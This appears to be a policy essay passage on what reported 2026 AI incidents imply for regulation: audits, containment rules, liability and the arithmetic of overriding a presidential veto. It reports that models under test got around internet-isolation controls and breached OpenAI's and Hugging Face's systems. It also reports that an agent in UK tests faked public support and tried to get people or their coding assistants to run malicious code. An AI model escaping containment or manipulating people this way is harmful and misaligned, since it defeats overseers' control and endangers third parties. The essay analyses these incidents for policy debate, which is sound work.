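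Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Audits are harder to place on the scale because their consequences differ. An audit that only produces a report belongs near the bottom. If a developer can't release a model without passing, the audit works like a licence and needs similar evidence to justify it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included both kinds.

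### What the incidents of 2026 change

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places this and two other incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control.

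One of the other incidents happened during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent created fake accounts to simulate public support and messaged real people to try to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that no agent escaped. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. The test therefore shows what an agent may do under those conditions, but not that a developer's containment failed.

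The July breach is strong enough evidence to justify containment rules even under a high standard, because it is an observed failure and not a forecast. It supports requiring companies to report incidents and to isolate and monitor their tests, including tests of unreleased models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour. If the company's own assessment is right, the problem may be confined to internal testing.

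For criminal hacking, the breach strengthens the evidence for a link between test scores and real attacks, which critics of AI risk models often question. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of a security start-up, told Scientific American that this is "no longer an academic topic". But the damage disclosed was limited, and one breach by a developer's own models isn't enough to estimate how often criminals would succeed. The breach adds no evidence on biological weapons or discrimination.

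People will disagree most about what the July breach implies for the risk of extinction. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control that people have no clear way to reverse, and the breach fell short of that. Still, suppose such a breach is three times as likely if advanced AI is hard to control as it is if control is easy. Someone who previously gave a 1% chance to "hard to control" should now give about 3%, and someone who gave 50% should give 75%. Both have good reason to worry more, but they still disagree. Someone who thinks such breaches are equally likely in either case should not change their estimate.

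The last view is close to that of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). It compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The government-backed response team that followed began with four part-time workers, and a wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop. The essay recommends building a similar capacity for AI incidents and warns against banning categories of experiments. It takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, but Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. Response teams are useful at almost any estimate of the risk, but they can't limit harm that is done before they can act.

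The incident also provided evidence that restrictions meant to hinder attackers can hinder their victims too. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face then could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones.

In Washington, people have used the same events to support different steps on the scale. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants Congress to study the systemic failures as a basis for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed making companies liable for attacks by their agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). A court can impose liability without a forecast because it can examine harm that has already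 occurred, but a lawsuit is little use if the damage is more than the company can pay.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, still favours light regulation and notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 56 Democratic senators, at least 11 Republican senators would also have to find the evidence strong enough.
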